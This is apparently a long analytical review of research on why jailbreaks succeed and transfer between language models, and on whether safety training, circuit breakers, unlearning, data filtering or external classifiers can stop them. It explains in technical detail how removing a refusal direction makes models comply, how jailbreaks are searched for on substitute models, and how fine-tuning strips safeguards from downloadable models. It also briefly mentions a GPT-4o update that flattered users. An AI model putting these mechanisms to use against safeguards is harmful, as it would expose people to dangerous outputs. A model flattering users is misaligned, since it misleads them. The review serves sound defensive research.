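*One Leak Away* (2025) comes closer to the thought experiment. The researchers used a pretrained model and several versions of it that had received different further training. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict from the original model's activity whether a jailbreak would work on the later versions. They then tested the probes on a version not used to train them. For descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat, probes reading roughly the fifteenth layer or later were right about 75% of the time or more.

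So the original model's representations carry information about which jailbreaks will survive further training, which somewhat favours the representation account. But Llama 2 7B Chat had already been through safety training, and its descendants could inherit the gaps in that training along with the representations. The probe's accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how often jailbreaks transferred. If 70% of them did, a probe that always predicted success would be right 70% of the time.

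### A single direction for refusal

Wei and colleagues could only watch what models did from the outside. Downloadable models allow researchers to look inside and change what they find. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. To find it, researchers average the activity over harmful requests, average it over harmless ones and subtract:

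$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

They can then remove this direction from any internal activity $a$:

$$a' = a - (\hat{r} \cdot a)\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and $\hat{r} \cdot a$ is the component of $a$ in that direction. If $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and $a = (3, 5)$, then $a'$ is $(0, 5)$. According to Angell and colleagues' summary, removing the direction from several downloadable models made them comply with requests that safety training had taught them to refuse, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

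Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial strings suppress this direction. That supports override, since a jailbreak that can push activation along the direction below a threshold does not have to hide the harm. It tells us less about why the activation is so easy to suppress. Safety training may have built only a weak link between recognising harm and refusing, which would be a failure of training. Other researchers later found that a subspace of several directions controls refusal better than a single direction does.

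*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (Ball et al.) also used the refusal direction to study transfer. Three properties were associated with success: how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix, how far the suffix pushes activity away from that direction, and how far it shifts activity in other directions. The first two combine like a subtraction. Suppose a model refuses when its activity along the refusal direction is above 1, and a suffix lowers that activity by 1.5. A request that starts at 2 falls to 0.5 and gets an answer, while one that starts at 3 falls to 1.5 and gets a refusal. How similar two requests were in meaning mattered much less. These results again favour override, but the third property means that the refusal direction cannot be the whole explanation.

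### Do jailbreaks hide the harm from the model?

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) asked whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. The study used 352 harmful requests, 26 kinds of jailbreak and seven downloadable models. Four of the models were easy to jailbreak, and the other three, all from the Llama family, were much more resistant.

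For each kind of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues recorded the activity in a middle layer at the end of the request, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector". They then tested jailbreaks that had worked, subtracting the vector of a different kind from the model's activity while it ran. In the four vulnerable models, almost all of the vectors cut the success rate from 100% to below 15%, and usually below 5%. They concluded that different kinds of jailbreak share an underlying mechanism.

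The similarity figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Vectors for different kinds of jailbreak had an average cosine similarity of between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. Cosine similarity compares directions and runs from −1 to 1. But every vector starts at the same point, the plain harmful request, which can itself make the vectors similar. If the plain request and two jailbreaks are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two vectors meet at 60 degrees, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Two jailbreaks that had nothing in common could therefore score about 0.5.

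Ball and colleagues included a control, an Italian translation of the requests, which failed as a jailbreak. Its vector was much less similar to the others. But translation may barely change the model's activity, in which case its vector would be short and point in an arbitrary direction. The control does not show what vector an unrelated change as large as a jailbreak would produce.

The shared starting point also affects the steering experiment. Subtracting any jailbreak vector adds some of the activity of the plain request, which the model refuses. So the experiment shows that jailbroken models can still refuse when their activity is pushed in the right direction, but it is weaker evidence that the jailbreaks had all pushed it away in the same manner.

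Ball and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites. Successful jailbreaks reduced activity along this direction in most models, although the size of the reduction did not predict how often a jailbreak worked. Next, they removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the steering. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

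| Model | After subtracting the jailbreak vector | With harmfulness removed from the vector | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

I left out two smaller Llama models because the paper gives the same middle figure (35.37%) for both, despite different sample sizes. At least one of those looks like a copying mistake.

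In four of the five models, much of the vector's ability to restore refusal came from the harmfulness direction, but in MPT 7B almost none did. The steering that produced the near-perfect result for Qwen also lowered its score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, the largest loss among the models.

Ball and colleagues describe jailbreaks as reducing the model's perception of harmfulness, which would support missing information or interference. But they built their harmfulness direction in nearly the same way as Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction. With plain requests, a model refuses almost exactly the harmful ones, so comparing harmful with harmless requests also compares refusals with answers. Ball and colleagues checked their direction by adding it to harmless questions and seeing the model refuse, but a refusal direction would have the same effect.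 A jailbreak that weakened this direction might have hidden the harm from the model, or might only have stopped the model from refusing. They also tried a version averaged over the whole request instead of taken from its last token, and the reduction was smaller in most models.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) reviews other research that has tried to separate a model's representation of harm from its refusal. Zou and colleagues found that in 90% of successful jailbreaks the model still represented the request as harmful. This is evidence that jailbreaks override refusal rather than exploit missing information about harm, though it came from only one model, Vicuna, and two kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues later found causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can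 switch off refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

If these results hold widely, the model already contains the information that better safety training needs. Some jailbreaks work without lowering harmfulness much, and Ball and colleagues draw on Wei's ideas to explain them. They suggest that the model may recognise the harm but fail to trigger a refusal, or may put following instructions first. They did not test encoded requests, so their results do not cover ciphers.

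### Attacks on text and attacks on internal activity

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* calls attacks on a model's text input "data-space" attacks and attacks on its internal activity "representation-space" attacks. The paper proves that only data-space attacks are guaranteed to transfer between networks with identical outputs, and the proof also quantifies the difference between the two types.

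The second network in the proof uses the first one's representations after a rotation, $Q$, and compensates for it when producing an output. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the first network's activity and causes harm $w \cdot \delta$. The same change in the second network causes $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For the most damaging attack of a given size, the second harm divided by the first is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the representation has $H$ numbers, the average size of that ratio is about

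$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 4096$ this comes to about 0.012, so the attack keeps roughly 1% of its strength. Half the time it also pushes the second network in the wrong direction, which for a jailbreak would be towards refusing.

Real networks do not differ by random rotations, so the researchers tested the idea on ten trained image classifiers with the same design but different random starting points. Altered images that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others, but changes to internal activity that fooled one rarely fooled the others. The occasional exceptions came from changes to the first layer, where the researchers suggest the networks had not yet diverged as much. They also attacked language models by inserting 80 trained vectors ahead of the request, and these attacks mostly failed to transfer too.

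These results weaken the inference that models share representations because jailbreaks transfer between them. According to the researchers, networks trained on similar data for similar purposes learn to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, even when their internal geometry differs. Text jailbreaks could therefore transfer because models have the same gaps in their safety training, which is consistent with the generalisation account.

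The later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning the models' representations restored transfer for attacks on internal activity. The two groups mean different things by similarity, so this result doesn't directly support Angell and colleagues. Their shared-neighbour measure doesn't change when every representation is rotated, because each text keeps the same neighbours. Two models could therefore have a perfect score of 1 and still share no attacks on their internal activity. The alignment that restored transfer is a stricter condition, and Angell and colleagues neither measured it nor showed that distillation produces it.

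### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Most of this research looks for a general mechanism behind jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja argue that different attacks may succeed for different reasons, and that an attack that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about hacking. Their method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of internal changes that would have made a model refuse a particular successful jailbreak.

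It starts from two versions of the same request, a plain one that the model refuses and a jailbroken one that it answers. It measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $K$, which is zero when the model gives both versions the same probabilities for the first token of its answer. LOCA then considers changing the jailbroken version's activity at one token, $h_i$, along one direction, $v$, to match the activity at the corresponding token of the plain version, $h^{\text{plain}}_i$. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many components that people can often interpret. The predicted effect of each change is

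$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_i} K \cdot v\right] \times \left[(h^{\text{plain}}_i - h_i) \cdot v\right]$$

The first bracket is how fast $K$ changes as the activity moves along $v$, and the second is how far the activity would have to move. If $K$ falls by 2 for every unit and the distance is 0.4 units, the predicted change in $K$ is −0.8. LOCA makes the change predicted to lower $K$ the most, recalculates the predictions for the others and repeats. Earlier methods chose all their changes at once and applied them to every token.

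Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods on 50 jailbroken requests, using models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed an average of six changes to restore refusal, while the earlier methods generally failed even after 20. In the earlier layers, the most important changes were in the words of the request. In the later layers, they were almost entirely in punctuation and the fixed tokens that follow a request.

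If a jailbreak spoiled the model's whole representation of a request, repairing it should take more than six changes. The result therefore supports the narrow-failure explanation, and it agrees with Arditi's finding that refusal depends on very little of a model's activity. But with 200 tokens and 10,000 directions, LOCA would pick its six changes from two million candidates, guided by which ones restore the refusal fastest. Small changes found by search often have large effects on neural networks, as jailbreaks themselves show. LOCA's six changes can therefore restore a refusal even if the jailbreak prevented it by altering something else.

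LOCA alone also does not show whether information was missing or overridden, because copying activity from the plain request could either supply a signal of harm or remove a competing one. The labels on its directions could help. If the changes mostly strengthened directions related to danger or crime, the jailbreak had probably hidden the harm. If they mostly weakened directions related to fiction or obedience, that would suggest the signal of harm was there all along. The answer could vary from one request to the next.

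Angell suggested in the talk that researchers may have failed to find the cause of jailbreaks because there are several, but allowed that they might all be connected through the representations. If the causes are unconnected, the "more fundamental flaw" in the June abstract is not a single flaw, and premise 5 would need a separate defence for each cause. The premise would be easiest to defend for jailbreaks that rely on interference, because reducing interference may make the model less capable. It looks weakest for ciphers, since a developer can add encoded requests to the safety training as soon as a model learns to read them.

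## Can stronger guardrails in the weights answer the attack?

If some jailbreaks override a refusal and others exploit gaps in safety training, better training should stop at least some of them. According to Premise 5, strengthening a guardrail in the weights cannot fix a model's exposure to jailbreaks found on a substitute. Angell and colleagues reached that conclusion without varying the strength of any guardrail. In their distillation experiments, every target kept its developer's safety training, and only the student changed. The 20 models in their first experiment differed in how often jailbreaks succeeded on them, but the AUROC does not reflect those differences.

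### What "robust" can mean

Whether training can fix this vulnerability depends on how robust the target has to be. The strictest standard requires that the target have no jailbreaks at all. A weaker standard requires only that jailbreaks found on a substitute fail on the target, even if someone with the target's weights could find others that work. The weakest requires only that finding a working jailbreak take more effort or money than the jailbreak is worth to the attacker.

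Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for judging models by how much effort it takes to break them. Computer security experts rate a system by its "work factor", the computation an adversary needs to break it, and consider whether an attack is feasible as well as whether it is possible. *Risk Under Pressure* compares a model that writes a defamatory article at the first request with one that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. In a test that allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both models.

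Stronger safety training could make the surrogate route more expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs \$20 to find a promising jailbreak on the surrogate, and 15% of these work on the target. A working jailbreak then costs about \$133 and takes about seven tries on the target. If stronger safety training cut the share to 1.5%, the cost would rise to about \$1,333 and the number of tries to 67, giving the provider many more chances to notice and ban the account. A few jailbreaks would still transfer, but many attackers would give up.

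Premise 5 is therefore easiest to defend on the strictest standard and hardest to defend on cost.

### A limit proved in theory

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about the strictest standard. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved ($P_-$) and one well-behaved ($P_+$):

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

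The number $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes it very small, but a prompt changes it, because text that the ill-behaved source would be more likely to write counts as evidence for that source. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved source against the well-behaved one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

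Suppose that each sentence of the prompt adds at least $\beta$, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. The odds then become even after about $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences, and every further sentence favours the ill-behaved source. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and assume that the ill-behaved source never averages above some negative level $\gamma$. Their theorem states that some prompt brings the whole model to within $\varepsilon$ of that level or below, and that its length in sentences is

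$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Estimates for Llama models and traits such as agreeableness put $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, the ill-behaved source's share, $\alpha$, is about two in a billion. If $\beta = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of 2.4 sentences. Safety training that made the share a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

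The theorem supports premise 5 only if several assumptions hold. The ill-behaved source must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the well-behaved source however long the text becomes. The attacker must also be free to write a prompt of the required length. Most importantly, $\alpha$ must be greater than zero. Wolf and colleagues conclude that weakening a behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. Their conclusion does not cover cases where a developer removes the behaviour.

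The experiments also did not test dangerous requests. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show an unwanted trait and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved source. Text sampled from the copy changed the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. But the traits were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which any fluent model can express, whereas helping with a weapon also requires knowledge.

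The proof also does not depend on representations. It would apply equally to a model whose representations resembled no other model's, so it does not explain why a jailbreak found on a substitute should work on the target. It supports the claim that some jailbreak survives any partial safeguard, but not the reason Angell and colleagues give for that claim.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out, though they leave the question open. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for a version without post-training. Suppose safety training raised $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 10 to 20 and $\beta$ from 2 to 10. The ill-behaved source would be about 22,000 times rarer, yet the number of sentences needed to reach even odds would fall from five to two.

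*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different limit, on how much any training method can increase reward for a given departure from the base model. It finds that generating several answers and keeping the best comes close to that limit. The limit concerns average behaviour, so it does not show how a model responds to someone searching for its worst behaviour.

### Training on more attacks

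The most direct way to strengthen a guardrail is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, train it to respond correctly to the attacks that succeeded, and repeat. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied how this works as models grow from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. It measured how much computation attackers and defenders needed, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam.

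Attackers had the advantage at every model size. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker had to increase its own, but by less than double, to keep the same success rate. For example, if the attacker's computation had to grow as the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times more would force the attacker to use only ten times more. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and larger models were often better at applying what they had learned to unfamiliar attacks. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of very large models might eventually gain the advantage.

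Later training for other purposes can weaken a guardrail. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four stages of one model, Tulu 3, on 200 harmful requests. Fixed jailbreak templates worked on every request before post-training and on 50% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose to 67% after preference optimisation and 90% after reinforcement learning. These later stages were meant to improve the model in general, so a developer who stops testing after the safety stage may release a model with a weaker guardrail than the one it tested.

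Extra safety training can also strengthen a model against one attack and weaken it against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Qwen3 4B with one trained for safety with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Kind of attack | Ordinary version | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting of the request by another model | 98% | 75% |
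| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% |
| Automated search for strings, using the weights | 36% | 67% |

A developer who tested only the first kind of attack would report a clear improvement. The result for automated search is less alarming for a closed model because an outsider cannot run that search on it directly, though they could run it on a substitute.

### Training the representations themselves

Premise 5 needs a reason why safety training could not change the relevant part of a model's representations. Some methods do try to change them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their internal activity breaks down when they start to produce harmful text. Their training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self and minimises

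$$L = c_s \max\bigl(0, \cos(r(x_s), r'(x_s))\bigr) + c_r \lVert r(x_r) - r'(x_r) \rVert$$

Here $r$ is the original model's representation of a text and $r'$ is the representation in the model being trained. The text $x_s$ is harmful and $x_r$ is harmless, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ weight the two parts. The first part falls to zero once the new representation of a harmful text is at right angles to the old one. The second part keeps the representations of harmless texts unchanged.

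Training with circuit breakers needs no examples of jailbreaks, because Zou and colleagues assume that the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. For models that already refuse, they removed the harmful requests from the training text and kept the answers, so that the text would trigger the harmful activity instead of a refusal. They then tested each model without an attack and under nine kinds of attack that it had not been trained on. The average success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, whereas adversarial training left it at 31.7%. On Llama 3 8B it fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Circuit breakers hardly affected general ability. Mistral's score on a conversation benchmark went from 7.60 to 7.53, whereas adversarial training lowered it to 6.00.

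This counts against the strongest version of premise 5. If capable models had to represent text in one shared way, turning the representations of harmful text at right angles should have reduced capability more than it did. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure uses harmless instructions, so it could miss this change, as with the training that Wertheizer and colleagues tested.

Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that the robustness of circuit breakers may be overestimated, because a modified attack on the numbers that represent the input succeeded every time. An outsider who can only send text to a closed model cannot carry out that attack directly. The result shows that circuit breakers fail the strictest standard, which allows inputs that are not text, but it leaves open whether they stop transferred text jailbreaks. *Improving Large Language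 Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) extends the circuit breaker method by training models to separate the representations of harmful and harmless text more clearly.

Nasr and colleagues, whose research Ehghaghi and colleagues cite, designed attacks specifically against 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. An attacker using a substitute model is in a weaker position, because the substitute lacks the target's defence unless distillation happens to pass it on. But a defence can also stop direct attacks and fail to stop those transferred from a substitute, as defensive distillation did for image classifiers.

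### Treating a disguised request like a plain one

A model often refuses a plain request but answers the same request in disguise. Consistency training, which Angell mentioned as a way to keep up with new attacks, uses the model's own response to the plain version to train it on the disguised one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

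The output version is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model answers the plain request, and then learns to give the same answer to the disguised request. The activation version instead trains the model to have the same internal activity in both cases, by minimising the average over layers $l$ and tokens $t$ of

$$\lVert h_{l,t}(\text{disguised}; \theta) - h_{l,t}(\text{plain}; \theta_0) \rVert^2$$

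Here $h$ is the activity, $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_0$ is the weights before training. Irpan and colleagues compared activity only at the final tokens that both versions of the request share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

Each model's training data consisted of 830 to 1,330 cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

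| Training | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation version | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output version | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one set of jailbreaks, the output version cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included kinds of jailbreak the model had not seen in training, so the improvement was more than memorisation. But Irpan and colleagues used fixed sets of jailbreaks, and did not report how the trained model performed against attacks designed for it.

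The activation version worked less well than the output version, which is also some evidence against the representation account. If jailbreaks worked because a disguise moved a request to the wrong place in the model's representations, one would expect moving it back to be the better cure. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 4B, the output version made the model's behaviour more consistent even though it pushed the internal activity for the two versions of a prompt further apart. That experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, so it may not carry over to jailbreaks. The activation version also adjusted only the shared tokens at the end of the prompt, so it did not fully test the account.

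The output version refused more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suggest this happened because they deliberately left out the usual training examples that teach a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, and they expect that adding these would reduce the problem. Missing information in the representations could also be the cause, though their explanation is more ordinary. The test sets for harmless requests were small, with 191 requests in all, and unrepresentative of what users normally ask.

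### Safety reasoning passed on by distillation

Developers can also use distillation to strengthen a guardrail. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, a strong model receives a harmful request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning before it responds. A student model then trains on the reasoning and the response without seeing the policy, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy.

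In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested deliberative alignment with seven teacher models and six student models. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe tendencies from before the training. Many students that first gave an unsafe response to a harmful request gave safe ones more than half the time when sampled eight times. The unsafe responses were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before the training. A larger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

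Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose safer responses. Their method generates eight responses and keeps the one whose internal representation is least like the original model's. It reduced attack success rates by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks. The reductions come from choosing among eight responses, not from the distillation, and they are relative, so a success rate of 40% would fall to between 26% and 29%. The students also lost some general ability, scoring 7.6% lower on a mathematics benchmark and 11.4% lower on a test of general knowledge.

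Wolf and colleagues' theory covers a similar defence. If a developer generates $n$ answers and always picks the best-behaved one, the attacker's prompt must be $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences longer. With $n = 8$ and $\beta = 10$, that is about a fifth of a sentence. The theory assumes the worst case, and Pathmanathan and Huang measured larger gains than that figure suggests, but the theory and the measurements both indicate that the guardrail makes unsafe answers rarer but not impossible.

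### Larger and better-trained targets

None of these experiments trained a substitute on a strengthened target and repeated the June attack. The closest evidence is on jailbreaks that transfer without distillation.

One of the ten tests of circuit breakers used jailbreaks that an automated method had developed on another model. Circuit breakers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 85.8% to 17.5% on Mistral 7B and from 17.4% to 2.1% on Llama 3 8B. So training the target can sharply reduce transfer from a source model that has not learned to imitate it. Premise 5 needs an experiment that tests whether a source distilled from the target would recover some of the lost success rate.

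Ehghaghi and colleagues ran automated searches for jailbreak strings on a substitute model, then tried the strings on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. The strings worked on 15% of requests. The paper names two different models as the substitute in different places, so we can't use this result to judge how transfer depends on the similarity between substitute and target. It does show that an attacker can get some working jailbreaks without searching on the target, though too few to reach the 50% mark that the paper uses to compare costs.

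Making a model larger protects it less than one might expect. Howe and colleagues found that larger models without safety training were not consistently harder to attack, but on a set of harmful requests, larger Qwen 2.5 models with safety training resisted better than smaller ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that an automated search needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights as on the version with 0.5 billion. Most of that increase comes from the larger model having 14 times as many weights, which makes each step of the search take roughly 14 times as much computation. For fixed templates, the computation needed rose less than threefold.

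The June paper itself notes that transfer is inconsistent, especially when the target has had heavy safety training. This fits the cost standard better than it fits premise 5, because it suggests an attacker gains less from a substitute as the target's guardrail improves.

### Suppressing an ability and removing it

Every method so far leaves the dangerous ability in the model and makes it harder to reach. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not cover a model that lacks the behaviour altogether, and no jailbreak can draw out knowledge that a model does not have. The difference between suppressing an ability and removing it therefore matters for premise 5.

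Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how large the difference can be. Unlearning means training a model to lose a chosen ability while keeping its others. To test whether the ability was really gone, they briefly fine-tuned the model on examples of it and measured how quickly it returned. This is a harsher test than a jailbreak because the attacker can change the weights.

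The researchers trained their own small models so that they knew exactly what each one had learned. They trained one, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. They trained another on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For comparison, they also trained "oracle" models without the unwanted material.

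In the first experiment, they tested unlearning under very favorable conditions. They trained a model that knew both subjects to match the oracle's output probabilities until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a network with random weights to match the same oracle. All three models then went through 500 steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted subject. The model that had once known the subject recovered it quickly, while the other two learned it slowly and at about the same pace. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers even though one of them still has the unwanted ability.

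Real developers do not have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used three existing unlearning methods to suppress the ability and distilled the result into a network with random weights. The new network behaved like its suppressed teacher but relearned the unwanted subject much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Better suppression made the students more resistant to relearning. In arithmetic, one method left a teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones, and its students resisted relearning better than those of a teacher left with 62% and 6.8% by another method.

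Distillation can carry a target's weaknesses into a substitute, as the June argument holds, and still leave suppressed abilities behind, as Lee and colleagues found. A student learns from what its teacher's answers reveal, and those answers show the teacher's habits of hedging, helping and refusing but barely show a suppressed ability. The students' starting points also matter. A fresh network has no earlier knowledge to recover, but the June students were pretrained models with dangerous knowledge of their own.

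Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tested a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + a\,b\,N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $b$ sets its scale and $a$ sets the extent of the damage. With $a = 0$ nothing changes, and with $a = 1$ nothing of the old weights remains. At $a = 0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gets some noise in addition. The student then learns from the undamaged suppressed model until it has regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted subjects, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

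The robustness score runs from 0, no better than suppression alone, to 1, as good as retraining on filtered data. As an invented example, suppose that after relearning, the suppressed model gets 80% of multiplication questions right, the retrained model 20% and the UNDO model 35%. UNDO has closed 45 of the 60 points between the other two, so it scores 0.75. Damaging the weights more raised the score but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

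The result was less clear on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B, then tested the model against seven kinds of relearning. UNDO consistently made the knowledge harder to recover, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. They suspect the model was not repaired enough, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining used. A large developer could distil on more. If it already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one, suppressing the ability first might take little extra compute.

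Removal suits only abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, such as making a pathogen more dangerous. A model that can write a persuasive letter can write a fraudulent one, and nobody can remove the second ability without removing the first. An attacker may also restore a removed ability by distilling it from another model's permitted answers.

### Leaving knowledge out of the pretraining data

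Developers can filter pretraining data so that a model never learns an ability they would otherwise have to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One multi-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as the training that followed, although it also removed many harmless documents.

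However, an attempt at filtering on gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filters work better on whole fields of science or engineering than on narrow scientific topics, and do not give lasting protection against tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It remains unclear how well filters can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

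More precise filters may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. This better balanced removing unwanted abilities with keeping useful ones, worked better on larger models, and remained effective after adversarial fine-tuning. The paper found that filtering and refusal training can add to each other's effect, and it recommends against relying on filtering alone.

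Lee and colleagues' approach needs far fewer labels than filtering and can start from an existing model. Filtering avoids having to damage and then repair a model, but a developer who misses something may find out only at the end of an expensive training run. Neither method gives complete protection once a model can look things up. Casper and colleagues describe a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats but could still answer questions about them when the relevant textbook or paper was in its input.

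Removing knowledge from a closed model limits what a transferred jailbreak can achieve, because the model may comply and still lack the information to give a useful answer. Premise 5 does not cover this partial defense against the surrogate attack, because removing knowledge changes what the weights contain rather than how firmly the model refuses.

### Models that anyone can download

If a model is downloadable, an attacker does not need a substitute, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of downloadable text models that were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

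Some developers try to make safety training or unlearning hard to reverse. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the best ordinary methods. Researchers who propose tamper-resistant methods often report that these withstand thousands of examples or more, but when other teams tested them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two tamper-resistant methods failed against simple, well-known attacks.

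The cost standard is hard to meet here. A model trained on filtered data can resist thousands of training steps, but even these may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. They add that the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data might be a greater obstacle, but nobody has established how great. Citing the June paper, they also list distillation among the ways of altering a model that researchers have not yet tried against tamper-resistant training.

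Developers of closed models can respond after an attack. In April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not replace gpt-oss in this way, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. A developer who releases weights has to get the safeguards right before release, yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading downloadable model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning beforehand.

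## Do guardrails outside the weights escape the argument?

Only a company that runs its own model can enforce a guardrail outside the weights. Angell and colleagues recommend such guardrails because developers can audit and upgrade them separately from the model, and because a classifier has only one job, while the model has to be both helpful and harmless. A classifier can also check a finished answer, which they give as a third reason. Recognising dangerous instructions in a finished text is usually easier than making sure a model never writes them.

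Their example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. They did not run their distillation attack against a model protected by these classifiers, so it is unclear whether their own argument also undermines the recommendation.

### How constitutional classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on both permitted and forbidden subjects. The researchers translate, reword and disguise these examples, partly with known jailbreak techniques, and train two classifiers on the results.

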